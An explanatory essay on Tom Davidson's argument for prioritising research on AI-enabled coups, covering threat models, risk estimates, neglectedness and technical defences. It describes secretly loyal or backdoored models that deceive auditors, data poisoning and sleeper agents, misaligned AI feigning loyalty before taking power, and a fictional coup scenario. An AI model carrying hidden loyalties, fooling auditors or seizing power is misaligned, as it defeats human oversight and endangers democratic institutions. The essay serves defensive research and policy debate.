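# Tom Davidson's Case for Prioritizing Research on AI-Enabled Coups

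## How advanced AI could let a small group seize a state

An AI-enabled coup is the illegitimate seizure of a state by one person or a small group using advanced AI. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, an AI strategy research organisation, described the threat with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They name heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI as the most likely plotters. They argue that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Davidson defended the argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, where he answered questions from the host, Daniel Filan.

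Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. It would beat top human experts at whatever matters for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots able to do a soldier's or a labourer's job. They thought such systems might plausibly exist within five or ten years. The number of copies matters as well as their skill. They estimate that if each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain, an AI company in 2030 could run millions or even billions of them around the clock. The rest of the argument depends on AI becoming this capable.

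### Why a coup needs people

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use the forces under their command to oust the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power until the old legal order is gone. Such a leader packs the courts, fills the legislature with loyalists and rewrites the law to shift authority to the executive. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though no one can date the change exactly. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by force or threat of force between 1950 and 2010, but such coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies. Mature democracies seem less safe from executive coups, and Davidson cites Hungary as an example.

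A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country, even though the rest of the army could outgun them. Davidson draws his explanation from *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath among themselves, so each backs whichever side they expect to win. These expectations are self-fulfilling. While everyone assumes that the army supports the government, a mutineer correctly expects to be arrested. Once everyone assumes that the army has joined the plotters, resistance becomes the dangerous choice, even for a soldier who despises them. Both situations are stable, so the plotters have to move the army from the first to the second. This is why they often capture the radio station and announce victory, in fairly measured terms, before they have fully secured it. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the army could carry out a coup this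 way, provided the rest never find out that most of them disapprove.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Winning over the army is therefore not always enough to keep power. In Ghana, Davidson recalls, a military regime became so unpopular across society that it ended up handing power back to a more democratic one. The ability to refuse is a strong check in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. The whole case for worrying about AI-enabled coups rests on rulers' need for consent, which would disappear if AI could do the work of all these people.

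### Loyalty and access

The simplest way to seize a state without other people's consent is through singular loyalty, meaning an AI system openly built to obey one person or small group above the law. A leader has to earn soldiers' allegiance and can lose it, whereas one design decision determines whom a whole fleet of robots obeys. Heads of state and senior commanders stand to gain most, since they already have a formal claim to give the orders.

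Forethought does not expect AI to turn out this way by default. Its researchers expect real pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in the armed forces, but they worry that this pressure could fail. Leaders have good reason to want obedient systems even if they have no plan to seize power, and some will push hard for them. Specifying what a military robot should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal is also difficult. And in a war, deploying now and settling the rules later may look like the lesser evil. Davidson thinks an American president might not even have to break the law. He told Filan that the Constitution is plainly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but it has no clause about robots, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army loyal to the commander-in-chief. A command structure in which no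 individual controls enough machines to seize power, together with systems that refuse illegal orders, would block this route.

A secret loyalty is harder to create than an open one, and much harder to detect. Someone deliberately makes an AI system serve a particular actor, called its principal, and the system hides this. An army could therefore check every rule about whose orders its machines obey and still end up with machines that serve someone else. The head of an AI company is the most likely principal, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also try. Forethought conceded in 2025 that secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent model would be difficult because it would take a lot of technical labour, and that the deception researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to spot. Its researchers expect this to change once AI systems do AI research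 themselves. A chief executive would then need no human accomplices, and one compromised generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next, so the decisive step might come long before an army buys any of them.

Blocking it would take auditors with deep access to the model and its training data, and security measures that apply to even the most senior executives. Buying from several independent developers also helps, though perhaps less than it seems. Filan suggested that a coup would be hard to start if a country's AI systems were as diverse as its people. Davidson replied that it would be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, because nothing would stop the 10%. Singh's logic applies to AI systems too, so a military AI that stands aside when the law is unclear may help the plotter.

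Exclusive access, the remaining risk factor, means that a few people have far stronger AI capabilities than everyone else. This can happen even if nobody has put AI into the army or the ministries. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, government centralisation and the head start from automating AI research would leave fewer developers at the frontier. Inside each developer, safety restrictions would keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, while executives or senior officials could demand an exemption. The remedies are to disclose what internal systems can do, share the strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks require it.

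Davidson is more guarded about exclusive access than about loyalty. He told Filan it is "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive coup. Its most obvious use would be to get political and technical advice on how to bring loyal systems into the state. Without those systems, a leader would need something like a private arsenal that AI designs and builds without human workers, and Davidson admits that this relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. AI may also take longer to become good at giving such advice. Davidson had found AI surprisingly persuasive by August 2025, but he expected strategic planning to lag behind coding and mathematics because there is no quick, automatic way to score a political plan.

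Filan asked why everyone else wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. In the exclusive access scenario, their AI is worse than the plotters'. For singular loyalty, Davidson answers that the state owns the hardware and holds the legal powers. A citizen's AI system can analyse and recommend as well as the president's, but nobody can install it on the robots the president controls.

Forethought uses a fictional Project Prometheus to illustrate how the factors combine. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Only he can consult the project's AI adviser. When he starts to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology, the adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation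 of systems passes this loyalty on to the next. Outside testers find nothing because no other organisation has AI capable of detecting it. The armed forces then adopt drones, tanks and communication networks loyal to Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The factors in the story complement each other. Obedient AI staff let Reeves plant the secret loyalty without witnesses, and his lead over the outside world keeps it hidden. But the story makes this very easy for him, because the government gives one man its only frontier project and nobody manages to stop him as he sends the researchers home. If there were a second developer of similar strength, the testers could use its AI to look for the secret loyalty. So Prometheus works well as an argument against a single unchecked project.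 It is much less informative about a world with several rival companies, where Forethought still sees a serious but significantly lower risk.

### The head of state and the company leader

Davidson and Filan mostly discussed two routes, the executive coup and the company coup. In a company coup, which Davidson calls a "corporate coup", leaders of an AI company use its systems to seize power over a state. The two routes differ mainly in what the plotters have to hide.

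A head of state could seize power largely in the open. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China is rising, the United States is rushing AI into its armed forces, and the president says that military AI naturally follows the commander-in-chief. The president argues that drones have never checked the legality of orders and have no reason to start now. Opponents call this crazy and warn that it would allow a coup, but the president has supporters and a record of punishing critics, and wins. The president then ignores one check after another, and each time it becomes clearer that nobody can do anything about it, since robots will clear the streets if protesters come. This strategy is obvious enough that it doesn't take a brilliant AI strategist to devise, and it need not involve much shooting. It requires only singular loyalty, meaning AI that is openly loyal to the president. However, a head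 of state does not control AI development, and gaining control would require heavy intervention in how private companies work.

The leader of an AI company starts with control of the AI but lacks public authority. Davidson could think of American firms that had arranged coups in poor countries, the original "banana republics", but of no arms manufacturer that had turned its own weapons on its government. He gives two reasons for this. The weapons have to be operated by soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and a country buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and the second would disappear if one company's AI ended up designing most military systems.

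Davidson concedes that a company taking this route might be discovered. A company has no legal claim to an army's obedience, so the AI's loyalty would have to stay secret. If OpenAI trained a secret loyalty into a future model, which he calls GPT-7, somebody might invent a better test five years later and expose the loyalty by running the test on a stored copy. Employees might also probe the model in ways the plotters had not foreseen, and records of the training data might survive. He suspects that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company leader who asked for an honest assessment would hear that discovery was likely.

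The other difficulty is gaining control of the armed forces. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of different kinds of military equipment. To control them all secretly, plotters would need their company's model to help design every one. Contractors would review the designs, with people or with weaker AI, and armies already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson said that secretly controlling so many systems "might just turn out not to be doable". Forethought's written report is less doubtful. It argues that if one project's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, they may share weaknesses, and that a company with a large enough industrial base could build its own force and avoid the army's systems. Which view is right depends on how far ahead the leading company gets. With a modest lead, the obstacles Davidson describes look serious, and the executive route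 looks like the more immediate danger.

### Whether a plotter could trust the AI

Filan offered another reason for hope, which he called "hopium". A company that builds a secretly loyal AI has shown that an AI can pass every outside test while pursuing a hidden goal. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would do the same. So the plotters should worry that their AI is only pretending to be loyal to them, and that their coup will end in AI takeover, with the AI holding power instead of them.

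Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from being disposed to. The company might have good evidence from its own research that the model has no hidden goals of its own. It might not even have to assume that the model is very good at deceiving. A model can pass the tests its makers trained it to pass, and fool auditors who use cruder methods, but still fail a sophisticated internal test it has never seen. For the same reason, he expects secret loyalties to become feasible before spontaneous scheming does. With a secret loyalty, a huge AI workforce researches how to hide it and trains the model accordingly, whereas a model that schemes spontaneously has to work everything out alone and get it right the first time.

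Filan then revised the objection, arguing that heads of AI companies have comfortable lives and that even a 5% chance that the AI has its own agenda is a large risk to take for a coup. The plotters would also have to deploy their AI faster and more widely than they otherwise would, or a competitor's systems would be guarding half the army. Davidson had not thought of this, and he agreed that a company that kept its AI out of the military for fear of misalignment would have the same reason not to use it in a coup. He added that he expects companies to deploy their systems everywhere regardless, and Filan agreed that a plotter who deploys a little more than planned is not taking on much extra risk.

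The objection shows only that cautious people would be deterred. A plotter who wrongly believes the AI is loyal can still attempt a coup. Forethought makes this point about coups in general, arguing that one staged with deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed until the AI systems take power for themselves.

### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

Forethought expected that there would be fewer developers at the frontier and that fewer people within each would have access to its best systems. Twenty months later, there is more evidence for narrowing access within developers than for a shrinking number of developers.

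Both depend on AI taking over AI research. A leader who wants to do without researchers needs systems that can decide which experiment to run next, as well as write the code for it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the first skill separately from coding, using eight AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

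The same data show a slower trend if one ignores computing time and looks only at the quality of the final result. By that measure, models have doubled their score every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, which is a large part of a researcher's job, and they chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked answers. So AI can now do some of the work that makes human researchers hard to replace, but companies have not replaced them yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens. These people could notice a plot and object to it.

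Forethought predicted that developers would withhold their strongest systems for safety reasons, and that forecast has held up well. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company's safety reasons are sound, but the pause could still leave insiders with systems that outsiders lack.

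Other parts of the same policy work against exclusive access. Nolan reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for laws that put outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. For the threat Davidson describes, the evaluators probably matter more than the delays, because a short wait slows everyone in the company equally, including anyone who might object, while evaluators can see what happens inside the company without working for its chief executive.

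The expectation of fewer frontier developers has fared worse, mainly because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have stayed close behind the handful of companies that lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the overall open-weight leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on two other measures. It also reports that in September closed models held the top four places on one widely used index and open models held the next four.

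How much safety a three-month lag provides depends on how much AI improves in that time. On the faster of the two TasteVal trends, 93 days is about one doubling, so the leader would be roughly twice as efficient at research as its open-weight competitor. On the slower trend, the leader's results would be only about 16% better. The comparison is rough because Raschka's index and TasteVal measure different things, but neither figure is close to Reeves's lead in the Prometheus story. Forethought would answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI research speeds itself up. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the computing power to run millions of copies of it. And Raschka compares only models that the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a plotter inside a company would be using one of those.

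## Why Davidson ranks the risk so high, and whether the ranking holds

Davidson said on AXRP that AI-enabled coups are "maybe second" among the dangers from advanced AI on importance alone, behind AI takeover. He puts them first when he also counts neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. He thinks one more person working on coups would now do more good than one more person working on AI takeover. He also considers coups more important than AI-assisted cyberattacks or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

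### The comparison with bioterrorism

Davidson admitted that he had not thought deeply about how coups compare with bioterrorism. His argument is mostly about who wants the outcome and whether they can get the technology. Very few people want to kill everyone, and AI developers can keep dangerous models away from them. Developers also test whether their models make bioterrorism much easier, so they will probably know if one does. AI will also help to build defences, which nearly everyone in power wants, and even a successful attack would probably leave survivors. By contrast, many people want more power, and by default a handful of them will control the most capable AI. Davidson finds it easy to imagine one of them seizing a state and holding it for a very long time.

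In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson's co-author Rose Hadshar explains why such a regime might last. Strikes and uprisings achieve little against a ruler who no longer needs anyone's consent. A government run by AI could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies. A coup in one country would not be enough for this last reason to apply, though Hadshar thinks a coup in the United States or China could lead to world dominance if that country also led in AI.

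Davidson expects an American coup to harm other countries even if it doesn't lead to world conquest. The United States now has many factions, some committed to democracy and trade, and its companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps the price down. A dictator could make all of those companies charge extortionate prices. Davidson considers the United States the most important case, but he thinks China and Russia also face a very large risk because their leaders already have so much power.

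Davidson's case for ranking bioterrorism lower depends on dangerous models staying out of terrorists' hands. He allowed that it might become necessary to stop the release of open models, depending on how far they trail closed ones and how fast defences arrive. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind, which leaves little time to prepare defences. That makes an attack with many deaths more likely than his argument suggests, but it raises the chance of extinction much less. So the ranking is reasonable for someone who cares most about permanent outcomes, as Davidson does, and weaker for someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next ten years. He gave no separate argument for ranking coups above cyberattacks.

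### Where the 10% comes from

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He gives roughly the same probability for AI takeover.

When Filan asked how he reached this conclusion, Davidson began with the developments he considers fairly likely. Very few companies will build superintelligent AI. The government could take control of how they use it if it tried, but if it doesn't, power will stay with company heads, who face few effective checks. He also expects them to use AI to gain at least a little extra influence. As an early sign, he mentioned Elon Musk changing the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk likes.

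Two further steps seem less likely to Davidson. Someone would have to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world has put checks in place. The plan would then have to work, which means getting the loyalty into military systems and being right that the AI isn't secretly misaligned. He suggested 40% for each step, or 16% for both. The total comes to 10% only if the fairly likely developments have a combined probability of about 63%. The result is very sensitive to these guesses. If each of the two steps had a 30% chance, the chance of both would be 9%, and at 50% each it would be 25%.

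While explaining this, Davidson began to think that the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive, and perhaps he should add the two risks. He had good reason to doubt his first total, since the steps he had just described belong mostly to the company route. A president who openly demands loyal robots doesn't need a secret loyalty. If each route had a 10% chance of succeeding, the total would be between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the two overlap.

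Davidson gave the same figure to Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, in an interview reposted as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Docker asked about the next 30 years, and Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup, again in the United States, at "10% or something". His answer to Filan had no time limit, so the two are consistent if nearly all the risk falls within 30 years. That fits what he told Docker, that the danger should pass once the AI systems running the government, army and economy are built to maintain a balance of power.

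He also told Docker that existing political trends would give a risk of around 2% without AI. If the 10% includes this, AI adds about eight percentage points. When asked about the next five years, he gave no number. He said he would see no risk over that period if AI were not likely to speed up AI research, but he could not rule out automated research within three years, superintelligence a year later and a seizure of power the year after that.

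### How neglectedness changes the ranking

Davidson thinks that coups and AI takeover are about equally likely, and he ranks AI takeover first on importance. He puts coups ahead overall only because fewer people work on them. People tend to do the most promising projects first, so each additional person has less valuable work left to do. In a simple model, each doubling of the workforce produces the same amount of progress, so the value of one more person is proportional to the importance of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it. If two problems are equally important and equally hard, but one has a tenth as many people, a newcomer does ten times as much good there.

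But a problem can be neglected because nobody can do much about it. 80,000 Hours concedes that so few people have tried to prevent this kind of power concentration that nobody yet knows what works. The forces behind it, such as AI replacing workers and one developer pulling far ahead, may be too strong to change. Work on a neglected problem can also do net harm if it makes another problem worse, for example by making coups less likely but AI takeover more likely.

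### If human takeover were a tenth as bad

Davidson introduced the report on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He claimed that the case for working on preventing coups would be strong even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. Human takeover here means one person or a small group seizing lasting power with AI doing the work. In the simple model, his claim holds if coups are about as likely and as preventable as AI takeover, and fewer than a tenth as many people work on preventing them.

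A commenter on Forethought's post objected that the logic fails. The commenter argued that the race between AI developers causes much of the risk of AI takeover, and that a human takeover would end the race. If human takeover is so much less bad than AI takeover, it might then be "the best thing that could happen to humanity", and working to prevent it would be a mistake.

Suppose that a future with no takeover is worth 1, one with a human takeover is worth 0.9 and one with an AI takeover is worth 0. Now make human takeover slightly more likely. The extra probability has to come from the other two outcomes. Call the share that comes from AI takeover q, so that 1 − q comes from no takeover. The futures that human takeover displaces were worth q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 on average, or simply 1 − q. Replacing them with a future worth 0.9 changes the expected value by

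0.9 − (1 − q) = q − 0.1

for each unit of probability moved. Human takeover therefore raises the expected value only if more than 10% of the probability it displaces would have been AI takeover.

The objection as it appeared on LessWrong relies on human takeover displacing the other two outcomes in proportion to their probability. Davidson's own figures then give a striking result. If human takeover and AI takeover each have a 10% chance, no takeover has 80%, and q is 10/90, or about 11%. Human takeover would be very slightly beneficial, and preventing it would be pointless. (His 10% for coups covers only the United States, so this is a rough check.)

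A commenter on LessWrong replied that human takeover mostly displaces futures with no takeover, which makes q much smaller. People staging a coup have to trust their AI, and they can't easily have humans oversee it, because most humans would oppose the coup. This gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI hands power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

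Another commenter doubted that this would prove much. A misaligned AI might find a human leader useful for a while after the coup and take over later. A country that allowed a coup has probably also neglected the audits and security measures that reduce the risk of AI takeover. And the international race might continue, unless the country had a big enough lead to end it. These are good reasons not to assume that alignment has gone well, but they also weaken the original objection, since they suggest that a human takeover would often fail to prevent an AI takeover. If a fifth of human takeovers later turned into AI takeovers, the average human takeover would be worth 0.72, and q would have to exceed 28% for a human takeover to do any good on average.

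A different reply was that some safeguards reduce the risk of both human and AI takeover. Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, and security against tampering make it harder for either a person or a misaligned AI to plant hidden goals in a model. Clear rules for government and military AI leave both with less room to seize power. The commenter added that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering ambitious people more power, and that this gets harder if nobody can seize power illegitimately. An important exception is merging AI development into one national project, which the commenter guessed would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely.

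This answers the charge that preventing coups is generally harmful, but it doesn't justify the ranking. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, an audit that cuts both risks by one percentage point is worth 0.01 for the AI takeover it prevents and 0.001 for the human takeover. Ten elevenths of its value comes from preventing AI takeover. A measure that prevents only coups loses all its value if it raises the risk of AI takeover by a tenth as much as it lowers the risk of human takeover. Another participant in the discussion, who had defended work on coups, accepted that anyone who believes the one-tenth figure has to be "pretty careful" about such side effects. Davidson's ranking is much easier to defend if human takeover is more than a tenth as bad as AI takeover.

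### Whether human takeover might be worse

Davidson had already written, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, that he leaned towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. His main reason is that he expects AI systems to be nicer than humans on average. People fall far short of their own moral standards, and evolution favored selfishness, while developers train today's AI to be cooperative, open-minded and kind. A human ruler may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. He also expects AI to handle difficult situations, including threats, more competently, though he grants that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

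If he is right, the objection about pre-empting AI takeover fails, because preventing an AI takeover does no good if the human takeover that replaces it is at least as bad.

A reader of the LessWrong version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, thought the argument was right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard. The niceness of current models is weaker evidence about how models would behave if their training had gone badly wrong, and those are the models most likely to seize power.

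A related point in the same LessWrong discussion is that we know much less about the values of future AI than about human values. Even if AI's values are better on average, they may vary more. An AI that seizes power probably has much worse values than the average AI, just as a person who seizes power is probably much worse than the average person. If AI values vary enough, the worst AIs can be worse than the worst people. Davidson's comparison of averages would then give the wrong answer about the AIs and people who seize power.

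Hadshar also thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power have other bad traits, and Davidson told Docker that one ruler is worse than ten, partly because a group brings more moral views and has to compromise. 80,000 Hours mentions the counterarguments that a ruler whose power is completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, and that AI might make everyone rich if the ruler allowed it. Hadshar doesn't find these arguments particularly compelling. But in *New 80k problem profile* (2025), a forum post about her profile, she calls her own reasons for opposing extreme power concentration "very woolly". She says it sounds bad and she dislikes the idea of a universe with one dominant actor.

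Davidson's views are hard to fit together here. If coups are as likely as AI takeover, and human takeover is at least as bad, coups should come first on importance, even without considering neglectedness. The most likely explanation is that a coup takes one country while an AI takeover would probably take the world, but he didn't say this to Filan. If so, the most relevant number is the chance that a coup leads to lasting control of the world, which his 10% doesn't measure.

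### How many people work on it

Hadshar's December 2025 profile has the best available headcount. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and fewer doing so full-time. As of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Besides coups, the profile covers a company or country growing so rich that existing institutions stop mattering, and people losing the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. The number working on coups alone must therefore have been smaller.

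This isn't independent support for Davidson, because Hadshar co-wrote the report with him and her forum post thanks him for helping with the profile. But in a field this small, insiders are also best placed to do the counting. A bigger problem for the argument is that it's unclear what counts as working on coups. Many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society already work against the concentration of power in general. And if alignment audits designed to catch misaligned AI also protect against coups, the people developing them are partly working on coups too. More overlap between the safeguards makes working on coups a safer bet, but it also means that coups are less neglected.

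Davidson's claim about technical research avoids some of this difficulty because it is narrower. He told Filan that many people have studied models that become misaligned by accident, while very few have tried to detect loyalties that someone planted and is trying to hide. Methods for the first problem may not work on the second. He also expects the work to become commercially important, because governments will want guarantees about the AI they buy. If he is right, companies will eventually have their own reason to fund it, and it will become less neglected.

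Some money and support had already arrived by the time the profile came out. A commenter on Hadshar's forum post, whose team at the funder Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) makes grants, rated the risk at least as high as that of AI takeover. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027, and invited anyone who had a plan to apply for funding to change careers. Forethought was collecting the names of interested people and offering some of them funding or mentorship. More technical papers on secret loyalties followed in 2026, so a few dozen people is probably now too low an estimate of the field's size, though even ten times as many would be a small field.

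The Coefficient commenter also expected "rough going for the first 50 people", who would have to work out what the problem is before they could do much about it. This is a reason to doubt the simple model in which the first people to join achieve the most, because someone who joins later, with a clear research agenda to follow, might get more done.

### Why 80,000 Hours tells most people not to work on it

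80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, yet it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. This is partly because there are few jobs, and no intervention yet inspires enough confidence to direct many people to it. For those who are well placed to work on the problem, however, it says doing so is "pretty likely to be your best option". Others who work at AI companies or on AI policy can still help by noticing when a decision would concentrate power.

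The other reason is that bad plans could backfire. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or provoke opposition from those who stand to gain. If everyone believes that everyone else is trying to seize power, some may try to do it first. A commenter on Davidson's LessWrong post described a cynical version of this, in which leaders who fear a coup install their own allies to supervise AI companies. Safeguards can also move the danger elsewhere. For example, government oversight can make a company coup harder but give officials more control over AI.

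None of this contradicts Davidson's claim about the value of one more researcher, as long as the researcher has good judgement and picks the right project. Both he and 80,000 Hours recommend less adversarial language. He suggests replacing talk of secret loyalties with "system integrity", the assurance that an AI system does what it is said to do and has not been tampered with. They agree less on which projects are safe. 80,000 Hours warns that a power-seeker could make better use of detailed threat models than of audits or transparency measures. When Filan asked what non-technical researchers could do, Davidson's first request was for more detailed threat modelling.

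## Technical research on detecting and preventing secret loyalties

On AXRP, Davidson first recommended that technical researchers work on detecting secret loyalties that a person is actively trying to hide. Most research on hidden goals doesn't cover this case. For example, Anthropic has trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they see evidence that a certain date has arrived and then misbehave. These models illustrate what misalignment could look like, but Anthropic did not design them to get past a determined human investigator.

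A human attacker makes the investigator's job harder, because an insider may know the company's tests and can prepare the model to pass them. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme unaided, because a human can help the model evade detection. If he is right, developers will first need tests that can withstand a human adversary, and success at detecting accidental misalignment won't show that their tests can do so.

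### When the defender reliably wins

Davidson most wants to know when the defender reliably wins, given what each side can see and change. At a minimum, an attacker can put text on the internet and hope that a developer trains on it. An employee may also be able to change the code or data for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and the defender may or may not see the change. After training, the defender may only be able to question the model, or may also be able to look inside it. Davidson wants researchers to study these combinations so that companies can set up their training to favour the defender.

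Filan asked how much of this was already AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be untrustworthy. Davidson thought the research went further than that. Researchers could take almost any test for misalignment and check whether it still works when someone has prepared the model for it. For example, they could check whether interpretability research, which tries to understand a model's internal workings, can still find a loyalty if the attacker has guessed which techniques the auditors will use. An audit that catches nine loyalties out of ten when the attacker knows nothing about it might catch none when the attacker can practise against it, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

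### Protecting a model against changes

Davidson also wants security teams to do more to prevent tampering with models. Much of AI security tries to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, but someone planting a secret loyalty has to change the weights. Davidson thinks it would be fairly easy to work out which measures best prevent unauthorised changes, and that companies should then give those measures more priority.

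One measure is to separate the people who shape a model's behaviour from the people who test it. Davidson thinks the staff who shape the model are best placed to plant a loyalty, and that they could also prepare the model to pass the tests if they had access to the testers' code. Separation removes that access, but it won't help if the two teams collude or an executive can overrule them both. It also has drawbacks. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that dividing up knowledge of a company's data filters slows the work, may make the filters worse and concentrates power among the few people who understand them.

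A company can also require that other people review and approve its training code. This should expose an unreported stage of training, but it reveals much less about the data that the code uses, so the data need their own records. Davidson would apply the same rule to well-meaning staff. When Filan raised the idea of a worried employee quietly adding a safeguard against coups, Davidson was nervous because this is so similar to planting a secret loyalty. He would rather employees decided in advance what would make them blow the whistle.

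After training, the company can calculate a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. If the model in use has the same fingerprint as the model the auditors tested, nobody has swapped or edited it since. Filan suggested that computer chips could check this, and Davidson, who hadn't thought of it, liked the idea of having them do so regularly. But if the model was already secretly loyal when the company took the fingerprint, these checks won't detect the loyalty, because they only show whether the weights have changed. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the standing instructions a company gives its model, which Banerjee and Aarne want companies to verify too.

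Checking a model during training is much harder because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on repeatable training, so that an auditor could rerun the process and compare the results. This is difficult because training currently involves some randomness, and a full record of every step would take enormous storage. Even a perfect repeat would show only that the company used the code and data it declared. If the declared data contained something harmful, the second model would learn it too.

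Davidson also suggests that every company send a copy of its weights to an outside body, so that the company can't delete the evidence before better tests exist. Fingerprints would show that the copy matches the model in use, as long as the company fingerprints the model it is actually running. The copy would mainly serve as a deterrent. It might deter an executive who expects to answer to the courts in five years, but a test after a successful coup would come too late. The outside body would also need very good security, since it would hold every company's most valuable asset.

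### Davidson's plans for different levels of security

In January 2026, Davidson set out a research programme for the detection problem in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into the data from which a model learns. He believes it could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. He wants work on defences to start before then, mainly because good defences take many rounds of trial and error. The work would also help to forecast when serious attacks will become possible and to identify which security measures companies need to start building well in advance.

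He calls the note rough and sorts the research by how well companies protect themselves:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company stops anyone swapping the deployed model or its instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson's suggested share of new research effort | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

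Davidson suspects the leading companies are at Plan C. Better audits can't solve the problem there, because the audited model may not be the one people end up using. Researchers can still demonstrate the danger and hope that companies respond by improving their security.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time the risk is catastrophic, partly because very capable AI could help them build the record-keeping. Yet he gives more effort to Plan B. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have those records in time, and research for that situation can't wait. The danger is also greater under Plan B, so there is more risk to reduce. AI has become much better at research tasks since he wrote the note, which strengthens the argument that this work is urgent. Still, he sees Plan B as a stopgap. He expects audits without data records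 to ultimately prove insufficient, and he wants to study them partly to produce evidence of that.

The experiments would pit a red team, which tries to give a model harmful behaviour, against a blue team, which tries to detect or remove it. The blue team first adopts the best existing methods and keeps them fixed while the red team attacks. If the red team fails, it gets more access until it succeeds. Then the red team's method stays fixed while the blue team improves its own. If the blue team still can't detect or remove the behaviour, the experimenters give it extra advantages, such as more computing power, secrecy about its tests or the last chance to modify the model. When one of these advantages proves decisive, companies know that they have to give it to their own defenders.

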